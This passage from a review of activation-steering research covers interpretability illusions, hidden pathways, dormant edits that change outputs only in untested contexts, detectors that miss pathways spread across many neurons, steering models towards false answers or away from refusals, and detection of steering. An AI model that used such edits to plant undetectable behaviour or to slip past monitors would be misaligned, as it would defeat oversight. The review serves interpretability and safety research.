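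The patch works only because p differs between the inputs, even though the model doesn't use p. In a context where p is the same on both inputs, the patch does nothing, even if the real signal differs. If the signs of p are reversed, the patch sets q to −1 and lowers the score to −3. Since p has no effect on the output, training doesn't directly push p to track the answer in every context.

### The evidence in GPT-2

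An MLP layer in GPT-2 Small can contain many directions of both kinds. It expands the 768 numbers of the residual stream into 3,072 activations, then compresses them back to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space have no effect on the layer's output.

Makelov and colleagues tested one such layer on the task of completing a sentence with Mary or John. The layer lies between the heads that record the position of the repeated name and the name movers that read this record, and earlier work had found no significant role for it. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction by gradient descent until patching along it has the desired effect, in this case making the model choose the wrong name. They then tested the direction on prompts with new names and a new sentence pattern.

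| What the patch copies | Right name's lead removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that has no effect | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part the name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In the MLP layer, removing a part that has no effect by itself eliminated most of the patch's effect, as the argument predicts. The direction in the residual stream passed the same test. The theory also predicts that the most effective mixture has equal parts of each kind, each with a length of about 0.71. The actual lengths were 0.65 and 0.75.

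Makelov and colleagues expect the same thing in any MLP layer that lies between two components communicating through the stream but isn't used for the task. The layer reads the stream, so its activations carry the signal, partly in dimensions that its output ignores. Its output weights can also write in almost any direction, including the one that the later component reads. Neither fact depends on what the layer has learnt. To check this, they trained a direction on an MLP layer with random weights and added the resulting change to the real layer's output. This reduced the right name's lead even more than the original patch had.

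One could also describe the layer in this example as holding two signals whose effects always cancel, since the added score 2q equals (p + q) − (p − q). The diagonal patch breaks the cancellation by copying only the first signal. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but unlikely, because it would require near-perfect cancellation in every such layer, and because random weights are enough to produce the effect.

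### Whether it is an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They think these directions reflect how networks spread information over many neurons, and that a good method should find them. Ordinary activations vary partly in dimensions that later layers ignore, so even a genuine direction will usually have a component in those dimensions.

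Wu and colleagues support this with a toy network from Makelov and colleagues' paper. The network copies a number x to its output through three hidden activations, (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second activation plus the third, so the first has no effect. Makelov and colleagues treat the third activation as the genuine direction. Patching it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives an output of 5, but after removing the part of the direction that has no effect on the output, Wu and colleagues get only 1.8. The test would therefore reject a direction that both sides consider genuine.

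This result depends on not rescaling the shortened direction. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales it to length 1, and they expect this to strengthen their case. The rescaled patch gives 5 again, but so does the rescaled illusory direction, because a network with a single output has only one effective direction left after the removal. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works in GPT-2, where the layer has 768 outputs.

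Their other objections concern the evidence. The patch flips 4.2 per cent of answers in a model that gets 91.6 per cent right, which they see as a failure to find anything. They add that a model could lose half of a tiny lead without any visible change in behaviour. This is possible, but the right name normally led by more than 3 logits, so the patch removed roughly 1.5. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components share this job, so patching any one of them should not be expected to flip many answers.

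The objection to a second experiment is stronger. In the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) trained a direction for each of 40 pairs of facts, for example to make a larger GPT-2 place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues point out that each direction had to work only on the pair it was trained on, and many meaningless directions could do that.

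The two sides disagree less about how common the effect is. Wu and colleagues agree that the geometry will be common in MLP layers, but find the evidence for its effects in real models weak. The conference version says that the effect seems strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset, and gives only an informal argument that it is widespread. Atticus Geiger is an author of both that version and Wu and colleagues' reply.

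The label matters little to an experimenter who only wants to change the output, but it matters to one who infers that the layer normally carries the signal. The random-weight result is hard to dismiss as an objection to that inference, because a direction that works in a random layer can't be evidence of what the layer learnt.

### How often edits leave the natural range

The problem extends beyond MLP layers. Grant and colleagues prove that copying single coordinates from one input's activation to another's will eventually produce an unnatural activation, unless the natural activations fill a box aligned with the coordinates. If they fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin, for instance, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle.

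They also measured the distance between edited and natural activations for three methods in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: adding an average difference, patching a learned subspace with a variant of DAS, and replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. All three moved the activations further from the natural distribution than an ordinary comparison sample was. This happened even with the autoencoder, whose reconstructions are supposed to leave the activations unchanged.

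Much of this divergence may be harmless. A change in a direction that all later layers ignore can't affect the output. If later layers use only the sign of an activation, changing it from 3 to 1 has no effect either, even if the model never produces a 1 together with the other values present. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a divergence is harmful depends on what the researcher is claiming. A change that cancels out by the end of a layer is harmless to a claim about the layer's output, but not to a claim about the individual weights inside it.

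In the worked example of harmful divergence, a small network gives answer A if the sum of three units is positive. It receives two kinds of A input and two kinds of B input. The vector is the average activation on A inputs minus the average activation on B inputs, which is the kind many steering experiments use.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
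| A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first kind, plus the vector | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second kind, plus the vector | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The vector works on both kinds of B input, and the sums match those of real A inputs. But on the first kind, the effect comes entirely from unit 3, which no ordinary input activates. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway. An experimenter who looked only at the answers would conclude that the vector had reproduced whatever makes an input an A.

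### Changes that wait for another context

Grant and colleagues show how a hidden pathway can cause a dormant behavioural change, which affects the output only in some contexts. They extend the network so that unit 3 also contributes, together with a signal from the context, to a third answer, C. The edited input of the first kind gives answer A, as intended, when the context signal is 0, but gives C when the signal is 0.9. Without the edit, a signal of 0.9 doesn't produce C from any of the A or B inputs.

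This is the hardest silent failure to catch because the edited model gives the right output in the test context, and repeating the test gives the same result. An edit that does nothing, or has the reverse effect, produces a wrong result that a better metric could reveal. Here the error appears only when the edit is combined with a context the experimenter hasn't tried, so testing the unedited model in that context wouldn't reveal it either. Since nobody can test every context, one alternative is to look for signs of the hidden pathway in the contexts they can test. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting any divergence that later layers could respond to, as well as testing edits in different contexts.

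### Detectors scored against planted pathways

Liu and Chen used their planted pathways, introduced in the first section, to test whether such signs can identify harmful edits in GPT-2 Small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit switches on only when a later layer's input goes beyond anything seen on the test prompts. To label a successful edit, they switched the planted units off and checked whether the answer changed back.

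In three of the four designs, the pathway pushes individual neurons outside their usual range. In the fourth, it spreads its effect across 128 neurons and keeps each within its usual range, so only their combination is unusual. The tasks were choosing "he" or "she" and choosing a singular or plural verb.

The table gives the range of average scores across models and tasks. A score is the chance that a detector ranks a success that used a planted pathway above a genuine success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

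| Detector | Unusual single neurons | Unusual combinations only |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Test proposed by Grant and colleagues | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Limiting later neurons to their usual range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Projecting later layers first, then limiting | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Liu and Chen suggest that distance at the edit is such a poor measure because a small, ordinary-looking change can alter the decision through a hidden pathway, while a genuine success often needs a larger change. Grant and colleagues test an edit by adding the unnatural part of the edited activation to other inputs and measuring the effect on the output.

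The last two detectors are Liu and Chen's own. They rerun the edited model while keeping later neurons within the range seen in natural runs with the same answer, and measure how much of the decision disappears. The high scores in the first column partly result from the method, because this limit removes the kind of activity that those pathways create. Liu and Chen therefore treat the first column as a sanity check and the second as the real test. In the second column, first projecting the later activations onto nearby natural patterns helped on most of the larger models' tasks, but no detector was reliable for "he" or "she" in Qwen.

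Even the best of these detectors could miss a dormant change, because they measure how much the current decision depends on unusual activity. An edit would score close to zero if it produced the right answer by the normal route but also activated a unit that matters only in another context.

The planted pathways also allow a controlled test of whether optimisation finds dormant routes. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the "he" or "she" task with one of the more visible pathways present, 81 to 100 per cent of its successes relied mainly on that pathway. High accuracy on a trained direction is therefore weak evidence that the direction matches the model's own mechanism.

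It is uncertain how often this happens in models where no pathway has been planted. As the first section reported, almost no successful edits in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia relied on out-of-range neurons. Results from Pythia-6.9B also give Wu and colleagues' view some support. When Liu and Chen barred DAS from using the direction it had first found and the main axis of variation, it still succeeded 2,232 times, and none of those successes detectably relied on out-of-range neurons. The genuine signal probably extends over many directions. In Qwen, however, about 30 per cent of the verb-task successes under similar restrictions did rely on such neurons. The measure used to detect this reliance caught at least 80 per cent of the more visible planted pathways but at most 2.6 per cent of those hidden in combinations, so it would have missed nearly all natural pathways of the hidden kind.

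### Moving edits back towards natural activations

If unnatural states cause the problem, one remedy is to move each edited activation back to the nearest natural one. In the two-activation example, this returns q to 0 and the patch stops working. That is the correct result for an experimenter studying the layer, since the layer never carried the signal, but it is a failure for someone who wants to control the output.

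In Grant and colleagues' three-unit network, projection removes too much. They project the first kind of edited B input onto the set of A activations and all mixtures of them. Unit 3 switches off and the answer is no longer A, which they take as confirmation that the effect came from divergence. But the second kind of edited B input, which had produced the answer A through a unit that real A inputs also use, projects to the same point and stops producing A too. That point is halfway between the two kinds of A input, and all three units are 0 there, which shows that a mixture of natural activations need not behave like any of them.

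Replacing the edited activation with one from a real A input would avoid this and give answer A through a normal unit. But it would also overwrite everything else the activation held about the original input, turning a targeted edit into a full patch. A projection therefore has to balance keeping the input's other details against staying close to states the model is known to produce.

Training an edit to stay natural seems to work better than correcting it afterwards. Grant and colleagues added a penalty to DAS for the distance between each patched activation and an average of natural activations that have the intended values. When given a low weight, the penalty reduced divergence in a 7-billion-parameter model without making the patch less accurate. They then restricted the penalty to the dimensions that affect behaviour and used it as the only training objective. In a synthetic task, divergence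 fell from 0.032 to 0.007 while accuracy stayed above 99 per cent, and the learned directions transferred better to classes absent from training. They caution that hidden pathways may remain even when divergence is smaller. The method also needs natural examples of the intended state, which may not exist when steering is meant to produce something new.

Liu and Chen's penalty applies to the later layers instead of the edited activation. In GPT-2, on the "he" or "she" task, it cut the share of DAS successes that relied on the more visible planted pathways from at least 98.5 per cent to under 5 per cent, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 per cent to 87–89 per cent. The penalty weakened the edit slightly, but it also redirected the search to the model's own mechanism.

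That worked because a natural route was available. When Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions that carry most of the genuine signal, the penalty lowered the success rate, in one case from 66 to 17 per cent, but at least 92 per cent of the remaining successes still used the planted pathways. They tested the penalty only on GPT-2 and defined natural activity using the same kind of prompts they edited. A state that is ordinary on those prompts may never occur in the context where someone later uses the edit.

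## Whether models recover while writing, and whether larger ones resist more

Repair by later layers happens within a single pass through the network. A language model makes a new pass for every token it writes, with its earlier words as input, so a long answer gives it more chances to return to the task. McKenzie and colleagues studied this slower recovery, which they call endogenous steering resistance. Of the five models they tested, only the largest showed it at a substantial rate, which suggests that steering may weaken as models grow. Other studies of model size disagree about whether it does.

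### Restarts while the vector stays on

McKenzie and colleagues used 38 requests for explanations, such as how to add two fractions or fold a fitted sheet. For each trial, they picked an SAE latent unrelated to the request and added its direction to the residual stream at every token of the answer. They left out abstract latents because a drift towards Hawaiian tourism is easier to recognise than a drift towards a diplomatic tone. A separate model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each answer into attempts wherever the steered model had openly started again, and scored each attempt from 0 to 100 on how well it answered the request.

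The researchers tuned the steering strength for each latent so that first attempts would score about 30 out of 100 on average. This makes the disruption roughly equal across models, however much steering each one needs. The experiment can therefore show what a model does once it is off topic, but not how hard it was to push the model off topic.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer in 7.4 per cent of 4,877 steered answers. In about half of those, its last attempt scored higher than its first, so it recovered in 3.8 per cent of all steered answers. The four smaller models, with between 2 and 27 billion parameters, each had a recovery rate below 1 per cent. In one recovery, steering towards body positions turned an explanation of probability into an account of standing, sitting and lying down. The model then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a much better explanation, though with a stray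 reference to Snell's law from optics.

None of the models restarted in 7,892 trials without steering, so the restarts are a response to the steering. They don't depend on SAE latents, since Llama-3.3-70B also recovered in 3.6 per cent of answers when steered with directions made from random Wikipedia articles.

Recovery seems to need a moderately strong edit, because a weak one leaves the model nothing to correct and a strong one reduces the answer to repetition. When the researchers tried ten strengths, the recovery rate peaked at 1.0 per cent, at a strength slightly below the usual setting. The rate was lower than in the main experiment because every latent got the same strength, which was too strong for some and too weak for others. The exact position of the peak is unreliable, since each strength was tested on about 226 answers and a rate of 1.0 per cent is only two or three recoveries.

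The researchers found the 26 latents mentioned in the section on standing opposition by comparing answers paired with the right prompt to answers paired with the wrong one. Ablating these latents cut the recovery rate from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent, a fall of 27 per cent, while the rate was 4.2 per cent when they ablated random latents with similar activity. On 20 new prompts, recoveries fell only from about 12 in 239 answers to about 9 in 238, too small a difference to confirm the effect.

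Only about half of the 26 latents are clearly more active on off-topic text, and ablating just the ones that are more active on relevant text also reduced recovery. The set therefore doesn't simply detect off-topic text, so McKenzie and colleagues claim only that it contributes to restarts.

Restarts are easy to encourage. When Llama-3.3-70B was prompted to stop and return to the subject if it noticed itself drifting, restarts rose from 7.4 to 31.7 per cent of answers and recoveries from 3.8 to 14.8 per cent. About half of the restarts improved the answer, with or without the instruction. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on invented examples of self-correction also made it restart more often, but its restarts were no more likely to help.

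### Reading the text or registering the edit

McKenzie and colleagues tested whether off-topic text alone can trigger a restart by having the unsteered model continue the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered answers. The model corrected itself in 7.0 to 13.5 per cent of cases, so the text alone can be enough. About 95 per cent of these corrections improved the answer.

On the same prompts, the steered model restarted in only 2 to 3 per cent of cases, and about half of its corrections helped. This comparison probably overstates the gap in restarts, because the researchers had to choose prompts that produced long off-topic passages, which excluded prompts where the steered model corrected itself early. Even so, the results give no reason to think that steering itself prompts restarts, and they suggest that it makes corrections worse.

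The model's behavior after a restart is harder to explain. Once the model has written a few relevant sentences, they could keep it on topic the same way the irrelevant ones prompted the restart. The researchers tested this on 447 recoveries, using a simpler relevance score that isn't comparable with the earlier one. They steered all three continuations below.

| What the model continued from | Average relevance |
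|---|---|
| Nothing but the prompt | 8.7 |
| A relevant passage written without steering | 30.4 |
| Its own restart | 54.5 |

The relevant passage, which was as long as the text after the restart, accounts for a little under half of the total improvement. The researchers suggest that the model's own correction may give it better context than a generic passage does, or that correcting itself may activate other internal processes.

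The last row's advantage may also come from how the sample was selected. The 447 cases were included because the answer had improved after the restart, while the other two rows are new continuations that could turn out well or badly. This favors the last row even if the restart did nothing special. A fairer comparison would cut each recovered answer off just after the words that announce the restart, generate several new steered continuations from there, and count all of them. Until someone does this, the size of the unexplained part is uncertain.

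All these figures leave out quiet recovery, in which a model drifts back to the subject without comment. McKenzie and colleagues built a second judge to detect it, but a human rater gave an average of only 3.3 out of 10 to the answers that the judge had scored 8 or higher, so they drew no conclusions from its scores. Smaller models may recover quietly more often than the results suggest.

The researchers also steered the two models at different depths, which weakens the comparison between them. They steered Llama-3.3-70B at layer 33 of 80, which they chose partly because recovery was clearer there, and Llama-3.1-8B at layer 19 of 32. The larger model therefore had 47 layers left to process the edit, while the smaller one had 13. The researchers say they can't separate the effect of size from those of architecture and training.

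### Models trained to report steering

Researchers can also ask a model whether someone has edited its activations. According to *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tried this on the company's Claude models in 2025 and found their reports unreliable. The paper also cites a later study of open models, which found signs of detection in the middle layers that the last layers suppressed.

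Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested whether training could make such reports reliable. They fine-tuned seven models on 500 concepts. In each case they added a concept's vector at the last token of the prompt and trained the model to say whether a concept had been injected and which one. Before training, the models detected at most 8.1 per cent of injections. After training, they detected between 43.3 and 95.5 per cent on 121 new concepts, with no false alarms on unedited runs. The edit came before the model had written anything, so the model can't have detected it by reading its own text.

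The study tested two model families at two sizes each, and in both the larger model learnt to detect more. The detection rate was 85.5 per cent for Qwen 2.5 7B and 95.5 per cent for Qwen 2.5 32B, and 43.3 per cent for Llama 3 8B and 86.9 per cent for Llama 3 70B.

The trained models detect only some kinds of tampering. Gemma 2 9B, the model the researchers examined most closely, detected almost no vectors whose directions were far from those used in training, even when the vectors had the same length and represented the same concepts as the training vectors.

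Detection didn't help the models resist, either. On 150 factual questions, steering towards a chosen wrong answer worked 4 to 25 percentage points more often on versions of five models trained to detect steering than on the originals. Part of the reason is that strong steering made the originals incoherent. At the highest strength, 55 per cent of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were garbled, and a garbled answer rarely contains the intended error. The training itself also did some damage. Even without steering, the share of harmful requests the same model complied with rose from 1 to 23 per cent. Learning to detect steering may therefore not be what made these models easier to steer, but it wasn't enough to protect them.

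### Studies in which larger models were harder to steer

A larger model could resist an edit by recovering while it writes, but it could also need a stronger edit, or become incoherent before the edit has its intended effect.

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered the versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each test question contained a harmful request and two possible replies, one refusing and one complying. The researchers tried every layer, recorded the largest change in how often the model chose to refuse, and fitted a curve to the three results:

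peak effect = 0.081 + 2.4 e^(−0.42x)

where x is the number of parameters in billions. This gives about 0.21 for the smallest model, 0.09 for the middle one and 0.08 for the largest. Nearly all of the fall therefore comes between 7 and 13 billion parameters. A curve with three adjustable numbers can pass through almost any three falling values, so the good fit says little about models of other sizes.

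Ali and colleagues suggest that the extra computation in a larger model "drowns out" the vector. If so, the effect should have fallen further from the 13-billion-parameter model to the 70-billion one, which has twice as many layers. They tested the vector at different layers but report no tests at different strengths, so it may have been too weak for the two larger models.

Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, compared OLMo-2 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They wanted to produce examples of bad behaviour for training safety classifiers, so an answer had to show the behaviour and still be usable. Their score is the harmonic mean of steering success S, coherence C and diversity of wording D:

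score = 3 / (1/S + 1/C + 1/D)

with each measure rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A low value on any one of the three pulls the whole score down. Across four behaviours and four ways of computing the vector, the smaller model did significantly better in 8 of the 16 combinations and the larger in 2. The other 6 were inconclusive.

Loss of coherence or diversity could have produced this result even if both models were equally steerable, but the 32-billion-parameter model also averaged lower on success alone. Deshpande and colleagues limit the conclusion to the OLMo family, from which they tested only these two sizes.

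*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a blog post, reports the most pessimistic result, from an informal test of Gemma 3 models. The models were asked what type of bird a caracara is. The right answer is a falcon, but a steering vector, the difference between the activations for "owl" and "hawk", was meant to make them answer "owl". The test also measured how much the same steering damaged their answers to five simple coding problems. Larger models had a narrower range of steering strengths that produced the wrong answer while leaving most of their coding ability intact, and the largest models became incoherent before they ever called the bird an owl. Two more questions, tried on the three smaller models, showed the same pattern.

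Three questions and five coding problems are a very small sample. In the discussion under the post, its author says the result may mostly reflect larger models' stronger factual recall, which is spread over more layers and therefore harder to override. The author is also unsure how far the result applies to steering towards anything other than a specific false fact.

### Studies that found no such decline

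*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* gives only indirect evidence of the opposite trend. It covers five Pythia models, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and 23 pairs of contrasting words such as "hot" and "cold". The number of concepts it counts as steerable rises from 5 in the smallest model to 9 in the two largest. It counts a concept as steerable if the right word can be read from an intermediate layer in more than 10 per cent of cases, by passing that layer's activations straight to the model's output step. This measure predicts steering well across concepts, but it doesn't measure steering directly.

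The same study measured how much steering raised the probability of the target word. From the smallest model to the largest, the average increases were 0.011, 0.038, 0.022, 0.030 and 0.037. The largest model's increase was more than three times the smallest's, but the second smallest model's was slightly higher still. The increases show no clear upward trend with size if the smallest model is left out.

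Steering which tool a language-model assistant calls, for example to check the weather or schedule a meeting, gives a more regular result. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged the activations from a few requests for each tool and used the difference between two averages to switch a call from one tool to the other. With five tools available, instruction-tuned models of 4 billion parameters or more switched in nearly all trials. With fifteen, the eight models in this size range wrote the target tool's full name for 56 to 78 per cent of tool pairs.

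On the longer list, larger models within a family tended to do better. The rate for Gemma 3 rose from 31 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 56, 73 and 78 per cent at 4, 12 and 27 billion. Qwen 3 went from 45 per cent at 0.6 billion to 78 per cent at 14 billion. The best models were close to the maximum possible rate of about 79 per cent. The limit arose because four of the tools had names beginning with "get", and an edit that affects only the first token can't choose between them.

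Wu, Wang and colleagues made the edit at the last layer, which is the main difficulty in using their results to judge whether larger models resist more. There, the edit worked much like raising the score of the target's first token, and no later layers remained to repair or counteract it, so even a larger model could not have resisted. In three models with 4 or 8 billion parameters, they showed that the direction also affects the choice from the middle layers. Comparing model sizes there would be more informative.

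In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) covered the widest range of sizes, with 17 models from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They steered the models towards concepts such as Paris on neutral prompts like "My favourite … is", and measured how much more likely words related to Paris became relative to words related to Tokyo. A concept passed only if the Tokyo vector had the reverse effect and random vectors had none.

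The first procedure was crude. It used the same layer and strength setting for every model and a score based on one token. In the Qwen3 family, the effect rose steadily from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, so steerability appeared to emerge with size. Correcting any one of three choices (the unit of strength, the score or the fixed setting) removed the trend. With all three corrected, steering worked at every size. The estimated change in the effect was +0.31 for each doubling of size (95 per cent interval −0.11 to +0.73), so the data fit a moderate rise, no change or a slight fall.

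All five models with between 24 and 72 billion parameters also showed positive effects, which rules out a general failure of steering at that scale. The effect may still be weaker in larger models, as Llama-3.1-70B scored 4.5 and its 8-billion-parameter relative scored 11.0. But that gap isn't reliable evidence of a decline, because Wu, Zhao and Chen searched fewer layers and strengths for the large models and so were more likely to miss the best setting.

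### How the strength setting can produce either trend

The same number on the strength dial can mean a different push in each model. A more comparable measure is

relative strength = α‖v‖ / r

where α is the setting, ‖v‖ is the length of the steering vector and r is the average length of the residual stream at that layer. In this invented example, two models respond identically to relative strength. The effect grows in proportion up to a relative strength of 0.2, where it is 20 points, and at 0.6 the answers are gibberish. The vector is 5 long in both models, but the stream is 50 long in the small one and 150 in the large one.

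| Setting α | Relative strength, small model | Effect | Relative strength, large model | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 20 | 0.07 | 7 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.20 | 20 |

Steering has the same best effect on both models, but an experimenter who uses a setting of 2 for both will conclude that the larger one resists steering. At a setting of 6, only the larger one appears steerable.

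Llama 3 behaves much like this. In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, steering worked at strengths up to about 2 in the 8-billion-parameter model and up to about 6 in the 70-billion one, and the best effect was the same in both. The larger model's response looked similar to the smaller one's but spread over a wider range of strengths. If Llama 2 is similar, using one strength for all sizes would make the larger models look resistant, as Ali and colleagues found. Using the same ten strengths for the OLMo models could also have put the larger one at a disadvantage, if its useful range starts higher.

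The error doesn't always run in that direction. In the Qwen3 models, the vector's length relative to the stream ranged from 0.12 to 0.27, with no regular relation to model size. Raw settings could therefore make resistance appear to rise, fall or zigzag with size, depending on which models an experimenter chose.

Which model appears more resistant can also depend on how damage is measured. In the Llama 3 study, the 70-billion-parameter model's open-ended answers lost coherence more slowly than the smaller model's. But at a setting of 2, with vectors built from 89 examples, the larger model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 8.4 per cent, while the smaller model's rose by 3.7 per cent.

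Calibration can't explain every result, because the larger Gemma 3 models still failed when the test swept the strength for each model. The task is a better explanation here. If a model has learned what a caracara is, the vector must override that answer, and a larger model usually encodes such facts more firmly. By contrast, nothing in the prompts about favourite things favours Tokyo over Paris. The studies that found a decline pushed models towards false facts or behaviour that developers train them to avoid, or tried to make chat models refuse more when they already refused most of the time.

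Perhaps, then, larger models are harder to steer only when the steering pushes against something they have learnt well. The tool experiments are weak evidence against this. Steering replaced the right tool with a wrong one and still worked better in larger models, but it was applied at the last layer, so no later layers could counteract it. The Llama 3 result is stronger evidence, because steering was no less effective at 70 billion parameters than in the smaller model, and one of the traits was power-seeking, which safety training should discourage. But that result is an average over many traits, most of which safety training has little need to discourage, such as extraversion and honesty, so it could hide a decline for power-seeking. It also comes from multiple-choice questions like those used to build the vectors. On realistic questions, the vectors made no obvious difference in either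 model.

### What a fair test would hold fixed

The fairest comparison would use several sizes from one family, trained as similarly as possible. Even the Qwen3 models fall short of this because, as Wu, Zhao and Chen point out, they come from separate training runs. Each size would need a full and equally fine-grained search over layers and relative strengths, and the final setting would need to be tested on new inputs.

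Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, works out much of such a procedure, but tests only four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the results don't show whether size matters. Raj first chooses the layer with the largest effect on the behaviour, then the strength that changes the behaviour most without lowering accuracy on any of three ability tests by more than a set limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. As a precaution, the limit applies to the lower end of the 95 per cent interval for the change in accuracy. Raj then fixes the layer and strength and tests them on new questions for both the behaviour and the abilities.

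In the last step, only 37.5 per cent of the chosen settings passed on new data with a limit of 1 point, and 72.7 per cent passed with a limit of 3 points. The gains in behaviour carried over well, so most of the failures came from the ability tests. A comparison of model sizes that reported each model's best setting without checking it again could therefore show a usable range that a model doesn't have.

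Two pushes of the same relative strength can affect two models differently, because one model may depend more on the edited direction. McKenzie and colleagues instead matched how much each model was disrupted, which suits a study of recovery but hides any difference in how easily models are disrupted. A study of model size should report both how large a push it takes to disrupt each model equally and how often each model then recovers. The judge would also have to recognise when a model recovers without announcing it, or models that announce their recoveries more often will appear more resistant.

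A fair comparison between model sizes also requires that steering has the same scope to change each model's behaviour. If a small model refuses 60 per cent of harmful requests and a large one 95 per cent, steering can add 40 points in the first and only 5 in the second. Researchers can avoid this by choosing questions on which every model favours the right answer by the same margin before steering. If the usable window still narrowed with size on those questions, firmer knowledge could not explain it. Applying the same vectors at an early, a middle and the last layer would then show whether the resistance depends on the layers after the edit.

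## Whether a changed output shows that the intended state was changed

The studies of model size count an edit as a success if the output moves in the intended direction. The output can move because the edit changed a value that the model then computes with, or because the edit made one answer more likely whatever the model is computing. Both kinds of edit pass a test on the current question, but they should have different results when the model has to use the value for something else. Shih and colleagues designed a task that can distinguish them.

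### Editing a value the model computes with

The task is like tracking a coin on a board with four squares. Each move takes the coin to another square and, depending on the move and the square, may also turn it over. The final square depends only on which moves the list contains, but the side facing up also depends on their order, so the model has to follow the moves one by one. Two versions of the task have different rules for when the coin turns over. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write down the square and the side after every move, before giving its final answer.

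They then edited the activations at the token recording the current side, at layer 12 of 28. Of the 3,584 dimensions there, they used 16 that capture the difference between the two sides, which they call a register. The edit is

edited activation = h + P(μ(other side) − μ(current side))

where h is the ordinary activation, μ is the average activation for a given side, and P keeps only the part within the register. The written token stays the same, so the text still has the coin showing heads while the register holds tails.

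If the model computes from the register, the next side it writes should follow from tails. It did in 80 per cent of cases in the first version and 91 per cent in the second. Random edits that also changed 16 dimensions had this effect in about 2 per cent of cases. Replacing the whole activation worked no better than the 16-dimension edit. Changing one dimension was enough in the first version, and changing two was enough in the second.

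An edit that merely pushed the model towards a particular answer could also produce some of these successes. To rule this out, the researchers kept the edited state fixed and changed the next move. The table shows what should happen if the coin starts on heads.

| Next move | No edit | Stored side changed to tails | Answer pushed towards tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the coin as it is | Heads | Tails | Tails |
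| Turns the coin over | Tails | Heads | Tails |

The two edits give the same result in the first row and differ only in the second. In this move-swap test, the model's answer matched the actual move more often than the alternative, by 57 percentage points in the first version and 68 in the second. In another test, the researchers copied in an activation from a real run where the coin next showed a different side from the one the current move required. The model's answer matched the current move in 80 and 90 per cent of cases, so the model was not just copying what had happened next in the other run.

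The current side could be read perfectly from the edited token in every model tested. But in the original model and one trained only on final answers, editing that token set the next side no more often than chance, so a value can be present without the model using it. The main result held in a second model, Mistral-7B, at 93 and 94 per cent.

It also partly held when Qwen wrote its own record of the moves. Among runs in which the record was correct up to the edit, the final answer followed the edited state 72 per cent of the time in the first version and 85 per cent in the second. These are strong results, but the training gave the model an explicit place to store the state, and most behaviours people want to steer have no such place, or nobody has found it.

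### Steering vectors much larger than natural changes

For comparison, Shih and colleagues steered the model with function vectors, which average the outputs of a few influential attention heads over many examples of a task. On the first version of the coin task, a function vector produced the intended next side in 64 per cent of new cases, not far below the register edit. But only about 6 to 13 per cent of its squared length lay in the register, and the change it made was more than twice as large as the register edit's.

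The 64 per cent is also hard to interpret, because simply pushing the answer towards one side would succeed half the time if moves that turn the coin are as common as moves that don't. The move-swap test would help show which mechanism produced the result, but the researchers report it only for the register edit.

They then tested edits on two language tasks. Qwen2.5-7B changed verbs from the present to the past tense, and Llama 3.1 8B translated English words into Spanish. A normal prompt contains ten worked examples followed by a question. A shuffled prompt pairs the same answers with the wrong words, so the examples no longer demonstrate the task. Each edit is meant to restore the right answer on the shuffled prompt. If steering works by recreating the model's natural state, copying in the activation from the normal prompt should work, and so should a steering vector no larger than the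 natural difference between the activations on the two prompts.

The table gives each edit's effect as a share of the gain from copying the natural activation at the last token into every remaining layer. That reference edit produced the right answer on all 64 test prompts in both models.

| Edit | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activation copied at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
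| Steering vector at natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Steering vector at full size | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Natural difference enlarged to the same size | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Vector for another task, same size | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction, same size | 0.175 | −0.316 |

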